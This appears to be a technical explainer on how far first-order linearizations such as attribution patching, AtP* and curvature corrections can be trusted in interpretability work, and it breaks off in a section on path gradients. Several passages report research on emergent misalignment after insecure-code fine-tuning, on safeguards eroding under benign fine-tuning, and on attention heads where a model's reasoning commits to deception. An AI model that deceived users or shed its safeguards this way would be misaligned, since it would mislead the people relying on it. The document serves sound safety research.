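# How Far First-Order Linearizations of Neural Networks Can Be Trusted in AI Safety Work

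## What a first-order linearization is and what safety researchers use it for

A neural network is a long chain of simple mathematical functions. Training sets its parameters, the fixed numbers inside those functions, and each new input then produces activations, the intermediate results on the way to an output. A first-order linearization, also called a first-order Taylor approximation, replaces the network's function near a chosen point with a straight line, which equals the function's value at that point plus its slope there times the distance from the point. AI safety researchers apply it to language models when an exact answer would take too much computation, for instance to find out which part of a model drives a behavior, which training examples caused it, or what further training will do to the model's safeguards.

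The direct way to learn what one part of a model does is to change that part and run the model again. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted the places where one could make such a change in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. For a single prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 2.7 billion, if each neuron at each token counts separately. A linear method can estimate the effects of all these changes with two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass, which computes the slopes. Questions about training data take even more computation to answer exactly, because each answer requires a new training run.

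### The estimate and its remainder

Let M be a metric, a single number read from the model's output, and let a be the activation of some component, which is a vector. Let δ be the displacement, the change in a whose effect someone wants to know. The first-order estimate is

M(a + δ) ≈ M(a) + ∇M·δ

where ∇M, the gradient, lists the slope of M along each coordinate of a, and the dot means multiplying coordinate by coordinate and adding up. The formula stays the same when a stands for the model's parameters, or for the weight that one example carries in training.

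The remainder is the error in the linear estimate. If M is smooth and the step is short, the largest part of the remainder is usually ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measure how each slope changes as each coordinate moves. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error this way and bound everything beyond the quadratic term by L₃‖δ‖³/6, where L₃ is an upper limit on how fast H can change along the path. Halving the step therefore halves the linear estimate, cuts the quadratic term to a quarter and the cubic bound to an eighth.

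The function f(x) = x² shows how step size affects the error of a linearization. At x = 1, its value is 1 and its slope is 2. For a step of 0.1, the tangent line predicts an increase of 0.2, and the function increases by 0.21. For a step of 2, the line predicts an increase of 4, and the function increases by 8. The slope is correct in both cases, and the error comes from the omitted quadratic term, which is δ² for a step of size δ. A step 20 times longer therefore makes the error 400 times larger. Adding the quadratic term makes the estimate exact because x² has no higher-order terms, but a language model generally does, so the same correction would still leave some error.

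Taylor's theorem guarantees that the linearization's error shrinks faster than the step δ as δ approaches zero. It does not bound the error for a particular step without a bound on the curvature along that step. Safety researchers often cannot choose a small δ. For example, if they want to know what happens when a component takes the value it had on a different prompt, the two prompts determine δ, which may be large.

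### The parts of a transformer that bend

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write its value after the last layer L as

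h_L = h₀ + Σ (Attnₖ + MLPₖ)

that is, the starting vector plus one attention output and one MLP output from every layer k. Written like that, the model looks like plain addition. But each term in the sum is itself a curved function of the stream that came before it.

Attention carries information from one token position to another. Each attention head scores the relevance of every permitted position and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total, so the weights are positive and sum to one. The head then takes a weighted average of vectors from those positions. If the weights are held fixed, the head's output is linear in the residual stream; the nonlinearity comes from the softmax. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear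 function to each coordinate, and multiplies by a second matrix.

Normalization rescales the stream, typically before each of these blocks and before the output. The common variants are LayerNorm, which subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and RMSNorm, which only divides by the root mean square. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so changing one component's contribution alters the scale of all the others. A final matrix produces the logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns them into probabilities. A typical metric M is the difference between two logits, such as those for the right and the wrong answer.

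### Five uses

Five methods rest on a straight line somewhere in this machinery, though each draws it in a different variable.

- Attribution patching linearizes the metric in a component's activation, taking the gap between its values on two contrasting prompts as the displacement, to find which components drive a behavior.
- Frozen normalization makes the output linear in the residual stream by holding the divisor at its value on one prompt, so that researchers can split the output into contributions from each component.
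- Analyses of steering vectors linearize the logits in α, the strength of a direction that someone adds to the activations, to ask whether that direction controls a trait such as truthfulness.
- Influence functions linearize a trained model's output in the weight of one training example, to estimate which data caused a behavior.
- Neural tangent models linearize the network's output in its parameters, around their values before training or fine-tuning, to predict what that training will do.

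Both questions about training come up in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated prompts. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) looked for the cause in the training data by comparing the gradients from training examples with the gradients from examples of the broader misbehavior. This method is related to the influence function but simpler. Its success was measured by AUC, which is 0.5 for a score that separates two groups no better than chance and 1 for a score that separates them perfectly. The method gave a useful signal for a fine-tuned Mistral model (AUC 0.865) but only a faint one for a fine-tuned Qwen model (0.604).

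*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used a linearization to predict the effect of training in advance. Before any training, it took the first update δ that the optimizer would make on a dataset and computed ∇M·δ, where M is a margin that tracks broad misalignment. The result correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how the margin later moved, in measurements that ran to step 375. This is surprisingly good for an extrapolation from a single step. It also fits *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026), which found that fine-tuning stays close to a linear model when a penalty keeps the parameters near their pretrained values, but only sometimes does without such a penalty.

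### Three things people call linear

A Taylor estimate approximates a function near a point. It requires only that the function be smooth there, regardless of what the activations mean.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction φ in activation space, so that the projection φᵀh measures how strongly the concept is present in an activation h, and adding a multiple of φ strengthens the concept. Barez and colleagues find support for a weak version, in which some concepts work this way, partly because simple linear classifiers can read concepts off activations. They cite known nonlinear representations as evidence against the strong version, in which all concepts work this way, and conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings. Whether the hypothesis is true has little bearing on whether a Taylor estimate is accurate, because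 later layers could respond in a sharply nonlinear way to a concept that is represented linearly.

Other linearizations are exact decompositions. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) froze a model's attention weights and normalization divisors at their values on one prompt. They also replaced the MLPs with more interpretable units, plus correction terms for those units' errors. The rebuilt model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and the direct effect of one unit on the input to another is linear. Summing these effects involves no approximation, but the sum is for one prompt and doesn't explain why the attention weights had the values they did.

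Such a decomposition splits up a model's output at one point, but it can mispredict how that output will change because, unlike a tangent line, it may have the wrong slope. Ameisen and colleagues compare their rebuilt model to a Taylor approximation only in that both match the original at a point and diverge further away. For example, if we write x² as x · x and freeze one factor at 1, the result, 1 · x, has the correct value at x = 1, but its slope is 1 where the true slope is 2. For a step of 0.1, it gives an increase of 0.1, while the tangent line gives 0.2 and the true increase is 0.21.

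When a researcher steers a model by adding αv to the residual stream at some layer, the model computes all the later layers in full, so the output is the exact output of the altered model. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) presents this intervention alongside its linearization, with which it can be confused. The linearization is o ≈ o₀ + αJv, where o is the logits and J is the matrix of their slopes with respect to the activations. It omits terms of order α². Researchers rely on it only when they infer something further from a successful run, such as that doubling the strength will double the effect.

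Steering successfully with v also doesn't show that v is the model's own direction for honesty, or whatever the trait was, although people often infer this. The inference fails even where the linear approximation is exact. If some other direction v₀ has no first-order effect on the logits (Jv₀ = 0), then v and v + v₀ steer equally well and produce the same behavior. Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on two models by adding random unit vectors perpendicular to v. The output scores differed by only about 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations on average. The test is weaker than the argument, because a random unit vector may simply be a small perturbation, and a vector perpendicular to v need not satisfy Jv₀ = 0.

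### Three sources of error

Derivative error occurs when an estimate is wrong because its slope is wrong. Influence functions are the standard example. Their slope contains the inverse of a matrix with one row and one column per parameter, which is too large to store for a model with billions of parameters. A common substitute, K-FAC, ignores the curvature between layers and splits each layer's block into two much smaller factors, so the slope is approximate however small the step.

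Finite-step error comes from following a correct slope too far, as in the x² example with a step of 2. A saturated softmax is a more realistic example. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions whose scores differ by 6, so that the favored position has a weight of 0.9975. The slope of that weight is about 0.0025 per unit of score. If a different prompt reduces the difference to zero, the linearization predicts that the weight will fall by 0.015, but it actually falls by almost 0.5. Kramár and colleagues traced many missed components to this flat region of the softmax.

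Researchers can tell these two errors apart by shrinking the step and comparing the estimate with an exact rerun. As the step shrinks, finite-step error fades relative to the estimate, but derivative error does not. For example, if someone took the slope of x² at 1 to be 1.8 instead of 2, their estimate of the change would be about 10% too low for every small step.

That test doesn't catch target mismatch, because the number is accurate but the conclusion is about something else. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, for example, the first-step forecast reaches a correlation of up to 0.80, but it mostly predicts how easily the margin moves for each cluster of test probes under either fine-tune. A control dataset with the same code, framed as educational, also raised the margin on average. The forecast predicts movement accurately but doesn't prove an effect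 specific to insecure code, as the paper points out.

### How accurate an estimate has to be

How far a first-order linearization can be trusted depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Δ is the true effect, Δ̂ is the estimate, and E = Δ − Δ̂ is the error.

The sign of an estimate is the easiest thing to get right. A claim that a component pushes a model towards refusal rather than away from it is correct as long as the error is smaller than the estimate. With a larger error, the sign can still be wrong. For example, the linearization of x² at x = 1 predicts that a step of −3 will lower x² by 6, but x² rises by 3.

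A ranking compares components, so errors that they share cancel. An estimate that doubled every effect would still rank the components correctly, even though every magnitude would be wrong. Two components stay in the right order as long as their errors differ by less than their estimates do. Shared errors don't cancel in a claim about magnitude, such as "this head accounts for 40% of the behavior", so that claim can be trusted only if E is small relative to Δ.

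Zhang and Wang report errors in both magnitude and ranking. On a factual recall task in Gemma-2-2B, attribution patching misjudged the effects of the five most important components by an average of 52% of the range of true effects, which rules out most claims about magnitude. But its ranking on the same task agreed with the exact one at a Kendall τ of 0.72, the highest they report. Ignoring ties, that means about 86% of pairs were in the right order. The lowest τ was 0.35, on Pythia-410M, which means about two-thirds were. Even a decent overall ranking can misplace an important component. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by exact intervention but 27th by the estimate, which understated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The reference list for that task had 20 heads, so a researcher who kept the top 20 estimates would have missed it.

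Claims that an effect is absent are the hardest to support with a linearization. When the estimated effect is close to zero, the relative error is uninformative, so the claim needs a bound on the absolute error E. For example, the slope of x² at x = 0 is zero, so the linearization predicts that a step of any length has no effect, but a step of 2 increases the function by 4.

A common argument that harmless fine-tuning leaves a model's safeguards intact has this form, and it can fail. Suppose the safeguards depend on d sensitive directions among the model's n parameters. The argument is that an update in a random direction puts only about d/n of its squared length into them, a tiny fraction when n is in the billions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how safeguards can degrade even when the starting gradient g misses the sensitive directions entirely.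 Under gradient descent with very small steps, the parameters have moved by about −tg + ½t²Hg after training time t, where H is now the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. The first term has no sensitive part, but Hg may well have one. Movement into the sensitive directions then grows as t². The damage is too small to notice at first but later increases quickly, because it grows with the square of that movement, or as t⁴.

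The proof assumes that the curvature couples the new task to the sensitive directions, and if the coupling is zero, this drift disappears. Researchers have to measure the strength of the coupling in a given model empirically, and they cannot determine it from a gradient measured before training begins.

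## Attribution patching and the effects it misses

Activation patching measures a component's effect on a model's behavior by replacing the component's activation with its value from a different prompt and rerunning the rest of the model. Attribution patching (AtP) estimates this effect for every component from a single gradient. It finds most of the components with large effects using a tiny fraction of the compute. But it scores some important components close to zero, and the usual check misses these because it reruns the model only for the highest-scoring components.

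### Activation patching, step by step

Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, which introduced the linear method under that name, uses a standard example. The language model GPT-2 Small reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and should continue with "Mary". A second prompt is identical except that Mary gives the bag, so the right answer is "John". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. The metric M is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The researcher replaces values in the model's run on one prompt, called the base, with values from its run on the other, called the contrast.

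1. Run the model on the contrast prompt and store its activations.
2. Run the model on the base prompt and record M.
3. Run the base prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation at one token position with the stored value, and let the later layers compute from it as usual.
4. Subtract the M of step 2 from the new M. The difference is the component's effect.

Steps 3 and 4 must be repeated for every component and position of interest. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for the procedure, including interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation.

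The two prompts differ in only one word, so the parts of the model that recognize English or predict that a name comes next behave almost identically in both runs and cancel out in the comparison. This isolates the choice between the two names, but the experiment can't show how the model predicts that a name comes next.

Either prompt can be the base, and the choice changes what the effect means. Suppose two heads can each produce the right answer without the other. If the base is the prompt without the behavior, restoring either head brings the behavior back, so both have large effects. If the base is the prompt with the behavior, disrupting either head has zero effect because the other still works. If the behavior needs both heads, the results are reversed. So exact patching can give zero for a component that takes part in the behavior, and so would a perfect estimate of it.

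### Two forward passes and one backward pass

AtP takes the first-order estimate ∇M·δ and uses the gap between the two prompts' activations as the displacement:

Δ̂ = (a_contrast − a_base) · ∇M(a_base)

A forward pass on the contrast prompt gives a_contrast, and a forward pass on the base prompt gives a_base. A single backward pass from M through the base run then gives the gradient of M with respect to every activation in the model. Estimating each component's effect from these values takes only multiplication and addition.

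On the 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, exact patching of single neurons would take 2.7 billion reruns. AtP takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many neurons there are, which is roughly the compute of four forward passes. In Nanda's smaller example, patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads at each of 100 token positions would take 120,000 reruns, about 30,000 times as much compute as AtP. Nanda admits the comparison is somewhat unfair, since a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together, then patch individual positions only for the heads that mattered.

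The estimates also add up within a layer. The score of an attention layer is the sum of its heads' scores, and the score of a head is the sum of its scores at each position. Scores from different layers can't be added this way, because part of an early head's effect comes from changing what later heads output.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the size of the component. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 Small, AtP approximated exact patching well for the outputs of heads and of most layers, but badly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP. Replacing the entire stream at a position is a large change, and because of normalization, a change's effect depends on its size relative to the stream. The first MLP seems to work in this model as an extension of the token embeddings, the vectors that represent words. There are only about 50,000 possible tokens, so Nanda thinks a linear approximation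 between two of them is unlikely to be accurate. Kramár and colleagues suggest ordinary activation patching for whole layers, which are usually few enough to patch one by one. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), a study of how models refuse requests, uses exact patching to pick the five layers with the largest effects on refusal, then AtP to score the components inside them. It also warns that an AtP score can have the opposite sign from the true effect.

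### Saturated attention

An attention head scores each position by comparing a query vector from the position that receives information with a key vector from the position that supplies it. In the saturated head from the earlier example, the scores of the two positions differ by 6, so the weight on the favored one is w = 1/(1 + e⁻⁶) = 0.9975, and its slope is w(1 − w) = 0.00247 per unit of score. If patching in a key from the contrast prompt moves the gap from 6 to −2, the head switches its attention to the other position. The weight on the originally favored position falls to 0.119, a change of −0.878. The linear estimate of this change is −8 × 0.00247 = −0.020, which is too small by a factor of 44.

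The error depends on where the slope is taken:

| Gap in base run | Gap after patch | Estimated change in weight | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −2 | −0.020 | −0.878 |
| −2 | 6 | +0.840 | +0.878 |
| 6 | −6 | −0.030 | −0.995 |

Swapping the two prompts would nearly remove the error in this example, because the softmax is much steeper at −2 than at 6. But this won't always work, because the softmax can be flat at both ends, as in the last row. Swapping the prompts also tests whether a component is sufficient rather than whether it is necessary. On the IOI task, Kramár and colleagues found that their improved version of AtP did notably worse when they restored activations than when they disrupted them, and they have no satisfactory explanation.

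Kramár and colleagues found that AtP missed effects because of saturation when they compared its estimated rankings with exact ones in Pythia-12B, using a prompt about Barcelona and Spain and a contrasting one about Beijing and China. Many of the components that AtP ranked far too low were queries and keys, and patching many of these changed the attention weights a great deal. Nanda's plots for GPT-2 Small had shown good agreement for queries and keys, so how much saturation matters probably varies with the model and the prompts.

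They fix this by no longer linearizing the softmax. For each patched query or key, they compute the new attention weights exactly, subtract the old ones, and multiply the difference by the gradient of M with respect to those attention weights. In the example, the estimate would use the true change of −0.878 and linearize only the rest of the model.

The repair takes less compute than two forward passes for all queries and keys together. The queries need one extra attention computation, which combines the contrast prompt's queries with the base prompt's keys. Keys are harder because each key affects the weights at every position that can attend to it, and the compute for the obvious method grows with the cube of the prompt's length. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to the square of the length, as in ordinary attention, by using the fact that when a single score changes, the weights on all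 the other positions keep their proportions to one another.

This repair corrects only the softmax that the patched query or key feeds directly. If the patch also shifts a saturated head several layers later, the estimate still relies on a linear approximation of that head. Zhang and Wang argue that most of AtP's error comes from the later network, so local repairs like this one leave much of it uncorrected.

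### Effects that nearly cancel

A component can affect the output directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. These effects often have opposite signs. In GPT-2 Small, for example, disabling one of the heads that copy the right name to the output causes other heads to partly replace its contribution.

Suppose that patching a component has a direct effect of 5 on M and an indirect effect of −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If the linear estimate gets the direct effect right but overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true value. With an overstatement of 11.1%, the estimated total would be almost exactly zero. An understatement of 10% would give 0.95, nearly twice the true value, but researchers are likely to check a component with an inflated score.

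Kramár and colleagues propose GradDrop to fix cancellation. It computes the estimate once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's contribution to zero. If the indirect effect runs through the dropped layer, it vanishes from that estimate and can no longer cancel the direct effect. GradDrop then sums the absolute values of these estimates and divides by L − 1 rather than the number of layers, L, because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero.

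In a model with 24 layers, suppose that the whole indirect effect of −4.95 passes through one later layer. Dropping that layer gives an estimate of 5, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping each of the other 22 gives 0.05. These estimates sum to 6.1, and dividing by 23 gives about 0.27. This is about half of the true value of 0.5 but five times the plain estimate, which may rank the component high enough for someone to check it. GradDrop takes absolute values, so it loses the sign of the effect.

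GradDrop takes L backward passes instead of one, though reusing intermediate results can roughly halve that. In Pythia-12B it greatly improved the ranks of the worst-missed neurons. To test whether cancellation had hidden these neurons, Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect of three of them by their total effect. A ratio well above 1 means that indirect effects offset most of the direct effect. Two of the neurons had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, against a median of 0.77 for neurons with any direct effect, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation that hid it must have been between indirect effects.

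Kramár and colleagues call the combination of both repairs AtP\* and recommend it for work on a single pair of prompts. GradDrop helps less when estimates are averaged over many pairs, because a component whose effects cancel on one pair often has a visible effect on another. The average must use the estimates' absolute values, since positive effects on some prompts could otherwise cancel negative effects on others. For such averages, Kramár and colleagues recommend the softmax repair alone for attention components and plain AtP for neurons.

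### A poor approximation that found better circuits

In an early test of AtP, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used it to find circuits, the small parts of a network that carry out a particular task. Their method, edge attribution patching, was introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. It scores edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another component's input. It computes (e_contrast − e_base)·∇M for the activation e on each edge and keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores. One backward pass is still enough because a component's input is the sum of its incoming edges, so all of those edges share the gradient at that input.

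Edge attribution patching was compared with ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), a slower search that removes edges one at a time and uses activation patching to decide whether each one matters. The three tasks were IOI, completing the documentation of a Python function, and Greater-Than. Researchers had already worked out a circuit for each task by hand, and these circuits were the correct answers for scoring. Edge attribution patching had the highest AUC on two of the tasks, and a version of ACDC had the highest on the third.

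Yet the AtP scores approximated exact patching poorly. On the Python task, Syed and colleagues found that a linear fit on the AtP scores explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27). The fitted line had a slope of 0.531, so they suggest that AtP overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

The slope is weak evidence for a general doubling. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation times the ratio of the two sets' spreads. An R² of 0.27 implies a correlation of about 0.52, so the spreads must have been almost equal, and the low slope comes mostly from scatter. The overestimate is clear for some individual edges, though. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved several outlying edges from their base to their contrast values, M changed steeply at first and then levelled off, so the tangent at the start overshot. The further examples they plot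 all involve edges from the model's embeddings.

Such a poor approximation can find better circuits partly because finding a circuit only requires separating the edges that matter from those that don't. Suppose four edges have true effects of 2, 1, 0.2 and 0.1, and AtP estimates them at 1.5, 4, 0 and 0.3. The R² is only 0.22, but any cutoff between 0.3 and 1.5 selects exactly the two edges that matter. Something similar happened on IOI, where only six edges outside the known circuit had scores beyond ±0.25.

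The two results also use different standards. The R² compares AtP with exact patching, while the AUC compares it with circuits that people found, which Syed and colleagues call imperfect. A method could match those circuits well without matching exact patching. ACDC also tests each edge after deleting others, so an early mistake can affect later decisions, and its output isn't simply a ranking by exact effects. Beating ACDC therefore doesn't show that a gradient is better than an exact measurement. When Syed and colleagues ran ACDC on the edges that AtP had kept, the combination did better than AtP alone on the Python task.

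The version of ACDC that won on the third task used KL divergence as its metric, which AtP can't use. KL divergence measures how far the patched output distribution is from the original. It is never negative and is zero when nothing has changed, so the unpatched run is a minimum, where every slope is zero. AtP would give every edge a score of zero, just as the tangent to x² at x = 0 predicts no change for any step.

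Later comparisons show that a single correlation can reveal little about how well estimated effects match exact ones. For the attention heads of Llama-3.1-70B, *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between estimated and exact effects, but a rank correlation of only 0.60. The top 20 heads by each method overlapped by 95% and the top 150 by 91%. A few heads with large effects can dominate an ordinary correlation, while a rank correlation gives equal weight to the many heads with almost no effect. The order of those heads hardly matters to someone who wants a shortlist of the most important ones.

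That shortlist would have been good, but the result doesn't hold for every model. In π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and instructions, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between AtP and exact patching (r = 0.089). When the prompts differed in a direction, AtP predicted a larger positive effect than for any other type of change, but the exact effect was negative.

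### What lies below the top of the list

Researchers usually rank all components by absolute AtP score and then run exact patching on those at the top, a step Kramár and colleagues call verification. This removes false positives, because exact patching reveals the true effect of any component that AtP overestimated. But the saturated head in the earlier example, with an estimate of −0.020 and a true effect of −0.878 on the attention weight, might rank below millions of other components and never be checked. Checking more components helps only if the researcher goes far enough down the list to reach that head, and checking all of them would require the computation that AtP was meant to avoid.

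This is why Nanda considers false negatives much worse than false positives in a screening method. False negatives matter for safety research too. *The Point of No Return* (2026), for example, studies where a model's written reasoning commits to deception. It ranks attention heads by AtP, with the deceptive continuation as the base and an honest one as the contrast, and sums each head's scores over the sentence where the model commits. Exact patching of the top heads can show that they contribute to the deception but can't rule out contributions from other heads.

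To account for this problem, Kramár and colleagues counted how many forward passes a method needs, including its own computation, to find and verify all of the K components with the largest true effects. One badly missed component can therefore raise a method's count greatly. They compared AtP with patching in random order and with methods that patch groups of components together, on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. AtP needed far fewer passes than the alternatives, and AtP\* needed fewer still. For attention, most of that further improvement came from the softmax repair. Finding only 90% of the important components took fewer passes, so the misses are a small minority. AtP was only somewhat less effective on an unrelated pair of random text passages. These tests measure how well the methods rank components, and Kramár and colleagues present no evidence on how accurate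 the estimated magnitudes are.

GradDrop hasn't always improved results enough to justify its extra computation. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) used AtP\* to choose which neurons of Gemma-2-9B to verify. On IOI, the total error left after verification was 1.286% of the total effect, compared with 1.292% when they chose neurons by plain AtP, and the procedure took a third longer with AtP\*. An average over thousands of neurons might not show that AtP\* had caught one or two that plain AtP missed, but in their main experiments, verification by plain AtP already found nearly all of the ten largest effects.

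Both repairs can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues add a statistical test for the unverified ones. They set aside the top-ranked components (1,024 in their example) and patch random subsets of the rest, including each component with a small probability p. For each component, they subtract the average effect of the subsets that exclude it from the average effect of those that include it. If effects roughly add, the other components' contributions average out, and the difference estimates that component's own effect. Every rerun provides data about every component, so the test doesn't need a separate rerun for each.

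The test gives an upper limit on the size of any effect that AtP\* could have missed. The limit is the smallest θ for which the data rule out an effect of θ or more in every remaining component, at a chosen confidence level such as 99%. Kramár and colleagues show two cases. In one, AtP\* had missed a large effect, and the limit settled near its true size fairly early. In the other, it had missed no large effect, and the limit kept falling as they added samples. When they averaged over many prompt pairs, the test took much less compute than verifying 1,024 components on every pair.

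Patching random subsets of components together also assumes that their effects add. If pairs of components interact, the estimate for a component is off by p times the sum of its interactions with all the others, where p is the probability of including each component in a subset. A smaller p reduces this bias, but each component then appears in fewer subsets, so reaching the same confidence takes more reruns. Kramár and colleagues used p = 0.01 and p = 0.03 when they tried random subsets as a search method.

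The limit also applies only to the effect of patching one component by itself, and redundancy can make that effect small. Nanda describes how this affects the backup heads in GPT-2 Small, which take over when another head fails. The full step from one prompt to the other may barely change M because the model compensates, even though M curves sharply along the way. A linear approximation at the start can then give a backup head a high score. Verification would discard that head as a false positive, although it is part of how the model does the task.

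## Correcting attribution patching with curvature, paths and exact measurements

The two repairs in AtP\* each address one known cause of missed effects. A more general approach is to estimate the error of the linear approximation, whatever its cause. Researchers have tried this using the curvature of the metric at the start of the step, gradients at several points along the step, and exact patches of a small sample of components.

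### Adding the quadratic term

Zhang and Wang compute the quadratic part of the error, ½δᵀHδ, and add it to the linear estimate Δ̂. The remaining error, Φ, is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6.

The Hessian H has a row and a column for every coordinate of the activation, but the correction needs only the vector Hδ, called a Hessian-vector product (HVP). A first backward pass gives the gradient g, and a second differentiates the dot product of g and δ to get Hδ. On Pythia-410M, the corrected estimates took 2.8 times as long as plain attribution patching.

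The quadratic term also serves as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score,

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

which is the size of the quadratic term relative to the linear estimate. At a score near 1, the omitted curvature could double the estimate or cancel it. They prove that the relative error |E|/|Δ̂| lies between (1 − α)R and (1 + α)R, where α is the largest possible Φ divided by the quadratic term. This is useful only if α is below 1, which a researcher usually can't confirm in advance. In their workflow, a researcher computes R for every component and corrects only those above a threshold between 0.1 and 0.3.

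For long steps, they split δ into K equal sub-steps, compute a gradient and an HVP at the start of each, and add the results. Each sub-step has a remainder of at most L₃(‖δ‖/K)³/6, so the total is at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²). Doubling K doubles the compute and cuts this bound to a quarter.

### The saturated head again

In the earlier example, a patch moves the gap between two attention scores from 6 to −2. The weight w on the favored position changes by −0.878, but the linear estimate is −0.020. The second derivative of the weight is w(1 − w)(1 − 2w), which is −0.00245 at a gap of 6. The quadratic term is therefore ½ × 64 × (−0.00245) = −0.079. The score is about 4, far above any threshold Zhang and Wang suggest.

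Adding the correction gives only −0.098, about a ninth of the true change. The softmax is so flat at a gap of 6 that its slope and curvature are both tiny, and we can't predict from them how steep it becomes near zero. Four sub-steps, starting at gaps of 6, 4, 2 and 0, contribute −0.010, −0.069, −0.370 and −0.500, for a total of −0.949, which is 8% too large. Eight sub-steps give −0.894.

| Gap before and after | Linear estimate | Score | One correction | Four sub-steps | True change |
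|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to −2 | −0.020 | 4.0 | −0.098 | −0.949 | −0.878 |
| −2 to 6 | +0.840 | 3.0 | +3.399 | +0.921 | +0.878 |
| 0 to −8 | −2.000 | 0 | −2.000 | −0.551 | −0.500 |

Detecting an error is easier than correcting it. The quadratic term only has to be large compared with the linear estimate to signal an error, but it has to equal nearly the whole error to correct the estimate. The GPT-2 head that attribution patching ranked 27th instead of 7th is an example from a real model. Its score of 1.32 clearly flags the error, but one correction raises its estimated effect only from 0.174 to 0.404, and the true effect is 0.765. The correction still moves the head up to 12th.

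Detection can fail too. For a patch from −2 to 6, the linear estimate is nearly right, but the score flags it and the correction turns it into an impossible value, since a weight can't change by more than 1. For a patch from 0 to −8, the estimate is four times too large, but the score is zero because the softmax has no curvature at 0, where it is steepest.

### Results on 14 model-task pairs

Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on attention heads in six models, from GPT-2 Small to Gemma-2-9B, using the IOI, Greater-Than and factual recall tasks. They used 35 to 280 prompts for each of 14 model-task pairs. They swapped names in the IOI prompts and replaced one token with a random one in the others. They report the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects.

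One correction lowered this error on 13 of the 14 pairs, though by very different amounts. For IOI in Llama-3.1-8B, the error fell from 19.8% to 8.4%, and five sub-steps reduced it to 3.5%. For factual recall in Gemma-2-9B, the error was 60.8% without a correction and still 56.9% with five sub-steps. The exception was IOI in Pythia-410M, where one correction raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%. Zhang and Wang attribute the increase to displacements too large for a single quadratic step, as in the second row of the table above. Five sub-steps did reduce the error, to 18.0%.

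A single correction usually improves the estimate but can make it much worse, and a researcher without exact results can't easily tell which has happened. Comparing the result from one sub-step with the result from several is a partial check. If they differ a lot, the single correction isn't reliable.

### How well the score finds bad estimates

Zhang and Wang tested how well the score identified estimates with a relative error above 50% among 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. The AUC was 0.70. At a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of all components. These included 89% of the components with bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged components had bad estimates.

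This tradeoff is reasonable for screening, because a false alarm only wastes some compute. But the score is a poor guide to which flagged components to correct first. Given these rates, an AUC as low as 0.70 implies that, among the flagged components, bad estimates tend to have lower scores than false alarms.

Zhang and Wang also report AUCs above 0.97 in every model they tested, but only for the upper three quartiles of components. They divided the components into quartiles, once by the size of the displacement and once by the size of the true effect, and computed an AUC within each quartile. Relative error is most erratic in the lowest quartile by true effect, because it involves dividing by a number close to zero, and few people looking for important components will mind errors there.

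But an AUC within a quartile leaves out comparisons between components in different quartiles. If bad estimates were spread evenly, those would make up three quarters of the comparisons behind the overall AUC. Someone who applies one threshold to every component depends on them too, so the relevant figure for Pythia-410M is the overall AUC of 0.70. Sorting by displacement first might help, and measuring displacement takes only two forward passes. Sorting by true effect isn't an option, because it requires the exact patches that the score is supposed to make unnecessary.

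### Gradients along the path

Averaging the slope over the whole step avoids overshoots like those that Syed and colleagues found, because

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ)·δ dt

holds exactly for any smooth M. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017 for measuring the importance of a model's inputs, approximates this integral with gradients at S points.

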